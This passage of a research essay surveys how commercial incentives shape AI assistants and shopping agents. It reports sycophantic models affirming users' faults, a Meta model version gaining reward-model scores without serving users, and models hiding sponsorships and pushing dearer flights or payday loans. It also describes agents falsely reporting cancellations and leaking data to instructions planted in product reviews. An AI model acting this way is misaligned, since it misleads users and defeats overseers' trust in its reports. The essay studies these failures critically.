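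Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, people who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

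The study compared an affirming model with a disapproving one and had no neutral model, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model persuading people to apologize, including some who may not have owed an apology. It also measured people's intentions right after a single conversation, not what later happened to their relationships. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on the reply's tone or its supposed source. In the other experiments, people's judgments did not differ significantly between warm and machine-like replies, or between replies they believed came from a human and those they believed came from an AI.

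Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the replies of a model that affirmed them as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. They considered sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective, perhaps because sycophantic replies often sound neutral. For example, when one user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

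### Approval, satisfaction and retention

Providers can learn from several kinds of user reaction, each of which can mislead them in a different way. *Approval* is a response to a single reply, such as a thumbs-up. Nora gives it before she knows whether her sister will speak to her again. *Satisfaction* is a judgment of the service over a longer period, such as in an end-of-month survey. By then Nora may know how things turned out, but she may not connect her sister's silence with the advice. *Retention* is whether she comes back or renews her subscription, which she might do because the agent helps her, because she is lonely, or because leaving would be too hard. Knox and colleagues compare serving people's immediate wants to giving a cigarette to someone who wants to smoke now but also wants to quit. In Lange's view, using any of these measures to shape a model can create a conflict of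 loyalty.

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. To select training examples, the company also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials. The best raised the amount of use among active users by 19.4%.

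V12, the version that failed, beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, but usage fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis. It had learned to score well on the reward model without engaging people more. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

This safeguard keeps the reward tied to engagement, but doesn't ensure that engagement serves users' interests. Meta could discover the V12 problem in a week because it already measured how much people used the product. It would need a different measure to find out whether a model was making people's lives worse. Some of the training probably helped users. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, and the characters followed users' instructions more reliably.

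### Training for longer-term benefit

The simplest remedy is to change what raters reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that most of the reward for agreement doesn't come from cases where users need correcting. This is easier than redesigning the training method, and the choice of raters seems to matter, judging by the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

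A provider could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For Nora's two replies, it is 0.2, the gap between their rewards, which would leave each at its original 50%. The calculation is exact, but it assumes the provider can reliably detect agreement with a mistaken belief. People often flatter by leaving things out, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to do the same. The penalty also does not reduce flattery the model had before tuning.

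In Williams and colleagues' experiments, when another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

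These remedies needn't make agents cold. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for people's well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. An agent can sympathise with Nora about the quarrel and still suggest that she ring her sister. Cheng and colleagues found that tone made little difference to people's judgments, which supports separating emotional support from endorsement.

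A more ambitious approach is to reward what helps users in the long run. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure it. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should at least penalise advice that users come to regret, but it won't penalise advice whose harm they never notice, and users who leave in disgust may not answer a satisfaction survey. Williams and colleagues also expect manipulation to become more effective as training over longer conversations improves, since a model could then learn to influence people gradually. Their own attempts to train on conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to test this prediction.

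Timing is another difficulty. A provider could ask Nora in six months whether she and her sister are speaking, and her answer would be far more useful than a thumbs-up. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so by the time she replied, the model that advised her would probably have been replaced.

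## Advice that users cannot check

Nora will eventually find out whether her sister is speaking to her, so she has some way to judge the advice she got about their quarrel. She can't check some other advice this way. If an agent recommends a tablet for her blood pressure and her blood pressure falls, she won't learn whether a tablet at a fifth of the price would have worked as well.

Economists call something a *credence good* when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repairs are the usual example, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed a new gearbox. A restaurant meal isn't a credence good, because the diner knows by the end whether it was any good.

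People often buy credence goods, usually without serious harm. Mechanics have reputations to protect, doctors can lose their licences, and a suspicious customer can ask for a second opinion. An AI agent writes each user a private answer, so users can't compare notes as easily as a garage's customers can. But a second opinion from a rival chatbot is often free and takes about a minute.

### What a hidden payment is worth

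A *sponsored recommendation* is a recommendation of a product whose seller pays the provider. It may still be good advice, since the sponsor's product is sometimes the best one, but it becomes a problem when another product is better.

Suppose Nora asks an agent to find her a flight. One is available for $600, but the agent recommends an equivalent one for $1,350 because that airline pays the agent's provider a 10% commission. Nora loses $750, of which $135 goes to the provider and $615 to the airline. Both Nora and the provider would have been better off if she had paid the provider $150 to find the $600 flight. She would have saved $600, and the provider would have made $15 more. But she cannot tell whether advice she pays for is any more honest, so she has little reason to pay for it.

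The provider's main reason to hold back is that Nora might find out and leave. If d is the chance of that happening and L is the future profit the provider expects from her, steering her pays when

commission > d × L

If Nora is worth $500 in future profit, a $135 commission is worth taking as long as the chance of losing her is below 27%. That chance might be fairly high for a flight, because she could look up the price on another website. For the blood pressure tablet it is close to zero, so even a tiny commission is enough. This case is also easier to condemn than the doubled subscription, because Nora saw that price and could object to it, while here she doesn't know she is paying.

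### The flight-booking tests

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They describe seven such situations. An agent might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative, describe the sponsored product in false or flowery terms, hide the sponsorship, hide a flaw, send the user to a paid service for something it could do itself, or promote a service that is likely to harm the user. The list draws on US advertising rules and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs.

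In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues had 23 models play a travel assistant on a booking website. They named three sponsoring airlines in the instructions and asked the model to favour them, but did not order it to. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699, with similar schedules. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

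Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows results for five models across this and two later experiments. Where the table gives a range, the rate varied with how wealthy the customer seemed and whether the model reasoned before answering.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Brought up the sponsored flight when the customer had chosen another | Hid the sponsorship when bringing it up | Suggested a payday lender |
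|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Providers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Even among these five, a good result on one test did not reliably predict good results on the others. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it hardly ever mentioned the sponsorship.

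The middle columns come from an experiment in which the customer had already asked to book the cheaper airline by name. Every model still sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and the newer commercial models rarely hid the price. But on average across all the models, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight hid the sponsorship, which US regulators might treat as deceptive. Grok 4.1 Fast also described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice at least 93% of the time, although the sponsored flight cost about twice as much.

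A model that behaves this way is doing what the booking site asked, so the experiment shows how well models protect users when the company deploying them wants to steer those users. It doesn't show that models favour advertisers without being asked to. Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only in the customer's best interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't explain why.

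### Richer and poorer customers

The models recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 65% and 8%. The gap widened when models reasoned before answering, because they recommended the more expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off.

However, these customers differed in more than wealth. The well-off ones were surgeons and executives going to a concert or visiting friends, while the poorer ones worked in warehouses or fast food and were travelling to deal with an emergency. A model might have recommended the cheaper flight out of something like tact towards someone in trouble.

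A follow-up experiment avoids most of this problem by stating the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, along with a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. Wu and colleagues fitted the models' choices to a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much the customer's loss counts against recommending it, and γ measures how much the provider's commission counts in favour. An extra $750 is almost twice the wealth of someone with $400, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but the effect of the commission was less consistent.

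In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5, with 100 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The model recommended the sponsored option to customers with $200,000 six to nine times as often as to those with $500. The size of the commission made almost no difference, although raising it from 1% to 20% would multiply the booking site's income from each ticket by twenty. For this model, at least, naming the sponsor in the instructions was enough to get it to recommend the sponsored option.

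Richer customers' larger losses are hard to call fair, even though $750 matters less to a surgeon than to a warehouse worker, because the surgeon gets nothing for the money. Poorer customers weren't reliably safe either. In Wu and colleagues' study, when customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time. When poorer customers couldn't afford either flight, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the more expensive one 93% of the time. A few models treated poorer customers worse than richer ones. With reasoning, Llama-4 Maverick interrupted 53% of poorer customers' bookings to mention the sponsor, compared with 31% of richer customers' bookings.

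### Payday loans

A payday loan, a small, short-term loan at a very high cost, can leave someone paying for months, whereas an overpriced flight costs money only once. In another experiment, the model was instructed to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Users told the model that they couldn't afford, for example, their rent or insulin for a younger brother, and asked what to do.

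That condition gave the models an easy reason to leave the lenders out. Nine of the ten models tested still suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, but Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. GPT-5.1 did better in a parallel experiment, where users wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors sold study aids. In that experiment, it solved the problem and never mentioned a sponsor, while Gemini 3 Pro added a promotion in 39% of its replies.

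Maier and colleagues got even starker results, counting a payday-loan promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and in all 200 replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These counts may be too high because the researchers searched for lenders' names and general phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans also counted as promoting them. They checked 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

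### Asking for a neutral table

Maier and colleagues also looked for something an ordinary user could do about sponsored recommendations. In the flight test, they added one of four short requests to the customer's message and changed nothing else. These are the results for the ten open-weight models.

| Request added to the customer's message | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
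| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The last request reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together from 53% to zero. With GPT-4o, it worked better than anything the researchers tried on the company's side. Instructing the model to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate from 45% to just 26%.

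The 46.9% figure is uncertain because it depends on another language model's judgment of which flight each reply recommended. The average was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, but 71% when the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies. The rate after the table request stayed below 2% regardless of the judge, so the improvement is much more certain than the starting rate.

The table may not be the main reason the winning request worked. That request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and this instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4%. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without it. The customer probably mainly needed to say what "best" meant, which is easy when the options differ mostly in price. Both the table and the instruction also depend on the cheap flight being on the list. It always was in the experiment, but a booking site that wanted to steer its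 customers could leave it out.

Maier and colleagues hope that schools will teach people to ask for comparisons, and that price-comparison sites will do for AI recommendations what Skyscanner did for airfares. They don't think either will help the distressed borrower, who needs money today, can't shop around, and is worse off as soon as they take the loan. They tested added requests, such as asking for a table, only on flights. Even if asking for a table worked for loans, a neutral table would still list only payday lenders. The borrower might do better to ask the landlord for another week, and a helpful agent would have to suggest that without being asked. The remaining option is to train models to refuse to promote such loans, which Claude 4.5 Opus's results suggest is possible.

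### Drug advertisements

Medicines are much closer to a pure credence good than flights are. In *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave each model the same case with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before it. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

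The advertisement only described the product and, unlike the prompt in the flight test, contained no instruction to recommend anything. A provider could therefore bias its agent's advice unintentionally, just by letting the model read advertisements.

Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the lead researchers' institution, emphasises that advertisements influenced the models' recommendations even when several treatments were appropriate. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly worse drugs. That is good news for patients' health, though patients might still pay more. It also makes the influence very hard to spot, because a doctor who checked the answer would find nothing wrong with it. Only 29.9% of the models' free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. Shryock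 adds that the study didn't examine prescriptions, costs or patients' health.

According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French article on the study, the effect differed widely between companies. It was more than 20 percentage points for Google's three models and between 3 and 18 for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. When a model chose the advertised drug, its explanation repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments on average, compared with 19.4% when it chose something else. An important limitation is that the researchers put the advertisement directly into the question, which few patients would do.

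Removing advertisements wouldn't make the advice neutral. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes research by Daiju Ueda and colleagues in which five leading models strongly favoured particular drug products over others with the same active ingredient. The preferred products tended to be well-known brands that were highly visible online. In a simulation, following the models' choices would have raised the cost of the medicines substantially. This bias arose without anyone having to pay the AI providers, but a patient would find it just as hard to notice as a sponsored recommendation.

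### Advertising in real products

None of these experiments tested a public chatbot with its own advertising. OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and launched it in February. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles what the main companies had said about their own products as of May.

| Service | Paid advertising, as the company describes it |
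|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below the answer, for eligible users of the free version and Go, a cheaper subscription |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above or below the AI summary, and within it in some countries |
| Perplexity | Product listings that sellers can't pay to appear in |
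| Claude | None |

OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic promises that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers won't influence its responses. The booking assistant in the flight test, by contrast, had instructions to favour the sponsors in the answer itself. The payment also differs, because OpenAI charges advertisers for views or clicks. It doesn't automatically earn more when a user buys a more expensive flight, whereas it would with a commission.

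These arrangements are reassuring if the companies' descriptions are accurate, but users have no good way to check them. Qiu and Mei define the influence of an advertising arrangement as

P(product, with the arrangement) − P(product, without it)

where P is the probability that the system recommends the product to the same user in the same situation. Omar and colleagues measured exactly this difference for drug advertisements and found about 12.6 percentage points. They needed 258,559 responses in all, while a ChatGPT user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The provider could run the comparison easily.

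The drug study also suggests asking a provider whether its model sees the advertisements. In that experiment, the model read the advertisement before it answered. An advertisement couldn't affect the answer in this way if the provider chose it only after the model had written its answer, and kept it out of the model's view for the rest of the conversation. Two chatbots could differ in what the model sees and still look identical on the screen, with the same label in the same place.

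Advertising could also change the answers without promoting a particular product. An AI agent could suggest supplements to someone who complains of being tired before suggesting an earlier bedtime. Qiu and Mei distinguish product mentions from subtler influences, including how an answer is framed, which actions it nudges people towards and how it shapes what they want over the long term. They argue that the subtler influences matter more for users' autonomy, and that the industry and researchers have concentrated on product mentions because these are easiest to see. Evidence on the subtler influences is limited. Qiu and Mei also accept that commercial influence can help people, for example by pointing someone who is overwhelmed by choice to a product that suits them.

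### What advertising pays for

OpenAI makes a serious argument that advertising keeps the free version of ChatGPT available. A person who can't afford a subscription may be much better off with a good agent and some advertisements than with no agent.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) examines this argument with a mathematical model. In the model, a single company offers several plans and chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each. Users differ in how much they value quality, and advertising makes the service less useful to them. The company earns more from advertising when the service is better, which gives it a reason to improve the plans that carry ads.

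In this model, advertising extends useful service to people who would get none if the company relied on subscriptions alone. But when some plans have no advertising and others have a moderate amount, users on both are worse off than they would be under subscriptions alone. Users on the plans with moderate advertising get worse service. This makes those plans less tempting to users on the advertising-free plans, so the company can charge the latter more for the same service. A moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than no limit, and also better than a ban, which would remove income that pays for quality.

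This is a reasonable case against banning advertising outright, but it depends on one company being dominant, and ChatGPT has plenty of rivals. A deeper problem is that users in the model choose the plan that will be most useful to them after accounting for the effect of advertising. People can do that when an advertisement merely annoys them, but they may not know that they are losing anything when they follow a sponsored recommendation. A free plan could then cost them more than the subscription they were trying to avoid. Nora's flight would have paid for more than three years of a $20-a-month subscription.

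Letting people avoid advertisements without paying makes the arrangement fairer. Ji and colleagues note that when OpenAI launched advertising, free users could turn it off by accepting fewer messages a day. People who could not afford to pay still had a choice, although those who depend on ChatGPT most would find the limit hardest to accept.

### Whether people notice

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, works only if people see it and can act on it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, used OpenAI's models to build a chatbot that mentioned products in its replies. For example, it might mention LinkedIn Learning to someone who asked for career help. They randomly assigned 179 American adults to a version with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a small "Sponsored" link under each reply containing an advertisement. Participants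 used the chatbot for about half an hour, believing that the researchers were studying its personality.

About half of the people shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it. Most people who were shown advertisements noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said it felt as though the chatbot was just giving suggestions. Several asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop showing them, so a chatbot that could answer such requests honestly might help users more than a clickable label.

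Participants also found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than replies with no advertisements. They trusted the chatbot less when the advertisements were labelled, and many called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. Ji and colleagues cite a more recent experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which disclosing that a product was advertised made the AI seem less neutral, even when users had asked for that product. Providers therefore have a reason to leave advertisements unlabelled. If a company trained its model on users' ratings, as in the GPT-4o update, these results suggest that the ratings would favour the unlabelled version.

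Tang and colleagues' experiment probably exaggerates how easily people would miss the advertisements in ChatGPT, because those appear separately below the answer. But their chatbot advertised at every relevant opportunity, which might have made it easier to catch than a commercial chatbot that advertised occasionally. Only about 60 people saw the label, and most people in the trial had never used this chatbot before. Regular users might learn where to look for the label or learn to ignore it.

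Even if everybody reads a sponsorship label, it is more useful for advice they can check. If Nora sees that her flight is sponsored, she can spend two minutes looking for a cheaper one. If she sees that her tablet is sponsored, she knows to be suspicious but still can't tell whether the recommendation is wrong. And if an agent does the buying for her, she may never see the label.

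## Agents that buy and bargain for users

If Nora tells an agent to buy her flight, she may see only the receipt. Unlike bad advice, which she can choose not to follow, a bad purchase costs her money at once. Sellers can also influence the agent through the pages it reads and the services it uses, without having to persuade Nora herself.

Delegating to agents can still benefit users. Shahidi and Rusak expect agents to make markets more efficient by lowering transaction costs, though they also expect new frictions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office market in which Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees, who had no say once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, though one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Of the participants asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

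Suppose Nora asks an agent to buy her headphones. The agent may ask what she wants, then search for products, compare them, bargain over the price and pay. At each step, someone else can gain at her expense.

### The instruction

A provider can influence what a user buys through the questions its agent asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the other is better on the feature the user cares about most, and their batteries are equally good. If the agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, the user truthfully answers comfort. A recommender with no information about the sponsorship then picks the sponsored pair.

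Li used 40 simulated cases to test whether the question a shopper is asked can steer a recommender toward a sponsored product. After a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioning model that the platform would profit from one product made no difference. The share rose to 70% when Li told that model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Another model checked 20 of these recommendations and rated all of them consistent with what the user had said, though it rated the questions one-sided. An auditor would therefore need to read the whole conversation. The shoppers were invented and the steering appeared only when Li instructed the model to do it, so the study doesn't show that any company does this.

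Whoever sets up an agent decides whom it works for. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied which party a shopping agent was assigned to and concluded that the assigned role produces sponsorship bias. A shop's assistant and a personal agent could therefore treat the same shopper differently even if they run on the same model.

### The search

Online shops arrange their products to suit themselves, usually without breaking any rules. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with this, using nine imitation marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product. Given the same requests, products and prices, agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time when the shop was neutral, but only 17.3% of the time when it used eight common sales techniques.

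The table shows how one of the stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in the general-retail shop when set to reason only briefly.

| Sales techniques in use | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored products placed prominently | 63% |
| Search results that favour the shop's preferred products | 75% |
| Part of the price revealed late | 83% |
| Any one of the other five, such as discounts or scarcity claims | 90–98% |
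| All eight | 52% |

With more reasoning, the last figure rose to 90%. But in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, even this version succeeded in 90% of attempts only when the shop was neutral, and failed in all 50 attempts when the shop steered it. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Stopping early is sensible if the first page is a fair sample of the shop, but here the shop had chosen which products to put there.

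Human shoppers have the same weakness. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared agents with human shoppers across 7,000 sessions and found that the agents searched more extensively. A product's position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they reasoned little. So an agent could still do better than Nora would alone, even if it does worse than it would in a neutral shop.

Advertising can also reach agents through the outside tools they use, such as price-comparison services. Many of these tools connect to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). Servers that require a login may carry more ads.

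These advertisements were rare. Of the 6,499 that Pouryousef and colleagues collected, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsorship label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. Asking to buy something, rather than just asking about it, changed which advertisements the tools returned but not how they labelled them. Even a clear label might not help Nora, because the tool sends it to the model, which may not pass it on to her.

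Sellers of tools can also influence agents without paid advertising. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) finds that the descriptions companies write for their own tools affect which tool an agent picks.

### The choice between products

Once an agent has found some options, its choice can depend on how the shop presents them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents running on six models to an imitation online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. The researchers tested two *nudges*, changes in presentation that leave every option available.

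| Presentation | Nudged product chosen, no reasoning | Nudged product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept a default but slightly more likely to follow other customers. These figures measure how easily a shop can sway an agent, not how much the user loses. The agents knew nothing about the user's tastes and were told to pick whatever they preferred, so relying on customer satisfaction was reasonable.

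Well-known brands can have an advantage too. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered three models ten skincare products that were identical except for the brand name. In all 670 valid trials, the models recommended the one real brand over the nine invented ones. An invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 of a star higher to win half the time, so the real name mattered mostly when products were otherwise nearly equal. But *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that belonging to a chain hurt a hotel's chances as much as charging $7.20 more a night, while an environmental certificate helped as much as charging $46.40 less.

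Sellers can also make up the evidence that breaks a tie, which is more worrying. An unknown brand beat the real brand 73% of the time when Chu and Hou added invented clinical findings and similar claims of authority to its description. The claims were worth as much as a 15% price cut. Claims that stock was running out worked only 12% of the time. The real brand kept about 20% of the recommendations when one rival used authority claims, but 94% when all nine did. Each brand therefore has a reason to exaggerate, although shoppers learn nothing from it. True claims can also mislead agents if they have little to do with quality. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), popularity claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced shopping accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5%.

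### The negotiation

If the price is negotiable, the result can depend on whose agent is better. Anthropic tested this by running its office market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each employee's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the other two runs led to a real exchange of goods.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so people represented by Haiku lost a noticeable share of the value. They also completed about two fewer deals each. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

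People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people with Haiku rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A few dollars may not have mattered much to people trading with a $100 allowance from their employer, but they also had little way of knowing what a better agent would have got them.

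Other experiments give mixed results on how general this is. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. That would favour shops, since a large retailer can probably afford a better agent than most of its customers. However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining performance. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models tended to reach balanced deals, which weren't necessarily the best ones for the buyer. Paying for the strongest model is therefore an unreliable way to get a better price.

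An agent can also reveal how much its user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had agents shop for headphones for imaginary users who would pay between $50 and $500. Some agents received a description of the user, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. Others received only a budget and instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation with the seller and estimated the most the user would pay.

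When the agent had a description, the guess rose by $100 on average for every extra $100 a user was willing to pay, compared with only $21 with a secret budget. Removing details such as the user's job from the transcripts barely helped, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed what the user would pay. If a seller worked out that Nora would pay $200 for headphones that usually cost $120, it could ask for $195, and her agent might accept.

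No seller in the experiment set a price this way. The guesses were off by $48 on average, so a seller relying on them would sometimes ask too much and lose the sale. Nora could protect herself by giving the agent little more than a budget, but it would then know less about what she likes. That trade-off is hard when an agent already remembers a year of conversations.

### Payment, personal data and cancellation

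An agent that picks the right product can still harm its user at checkout. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bookings. To succeed, an agent had to make the right purchase, share only necessary data, ask permission where the user required it and report truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%, with a median of 28%. A simple rule-based program scored 100%, so the tasks were possible.

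Requests for data caused the most trouble. When a form added two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the share of bookings in which agents sent unnecessary personal details rose from 2.4% to 58%. In 24% of bookings, they sent something sensitive, such as a health condition or a Social Security number. When product reviews contained instructions asking AI assistants for personal details, agents sent at least one detail 41% of the time.

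In this test, sponsored labels had little effect, much less than in *CAVEAT*. Agents chose the more expensive, promoted product 12% of the time when it was labeled and 11% of the time when it wasn't. Liu suggests several reasons, including that the user had asked for the cheapest option that met their requirements and that the agent saw all six options with their prices. Liu didn't test these explanations, but the first fits the flight-booking results, where asking for the cheapest acceptable flight nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

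Liu also had agents cancel subscriptions while the platform offered discounts and pauses. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one. When the user had not, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three of the models accounted for almost all of these. Across both versions of the test, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of these the agent told the user that it had cancelled. A user told this would keep paying for the service and have no reason to try again.

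Making agents ask before every step would prevent many of these failures but defeat the purpose of delegating. The more successful models in Liu's test asked fewer unnecessary questions and were better at detecting when a question was needed.

### When competition between platforms helps

Nora's agent could ask ten shops instead of one. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) gives a formula for how much this improves the agent's chance of seeing the best product. If three of the ten shops stock it and each has a 50% chance of putting it forward, the agent has a 15% chance of seeing it by asking one shop at random and an 87.5% chance by asking all ten. But asking more shops also increases competition for the agent's attention, and the agent still has to recognise the best product.

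*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when platforms can exaggerate how well a product suits the user. If the agent believes their claims, one possible equilibrium is for every platform to claim a perfect match. The agent then chooses at random, and the user gains nothing from the competition between platforms.

The agent can do better by remembering how far each platform's past claims differed from what the user got. In the version of the model where it relies on its latest purchase from each platform, users are sure to do at least as well on average as with their original platform if

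T ≥ n ÷ (G − v/2k)

T is the number of purchases and n is the number of platforms. G is how much users would gain from accurate comparisons, on a scale where a worthless purchase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. v is the most that any platform's exaggeration varies, and k measures how random the agent's choices are. The guarantee requires G to be larger than v/2k.

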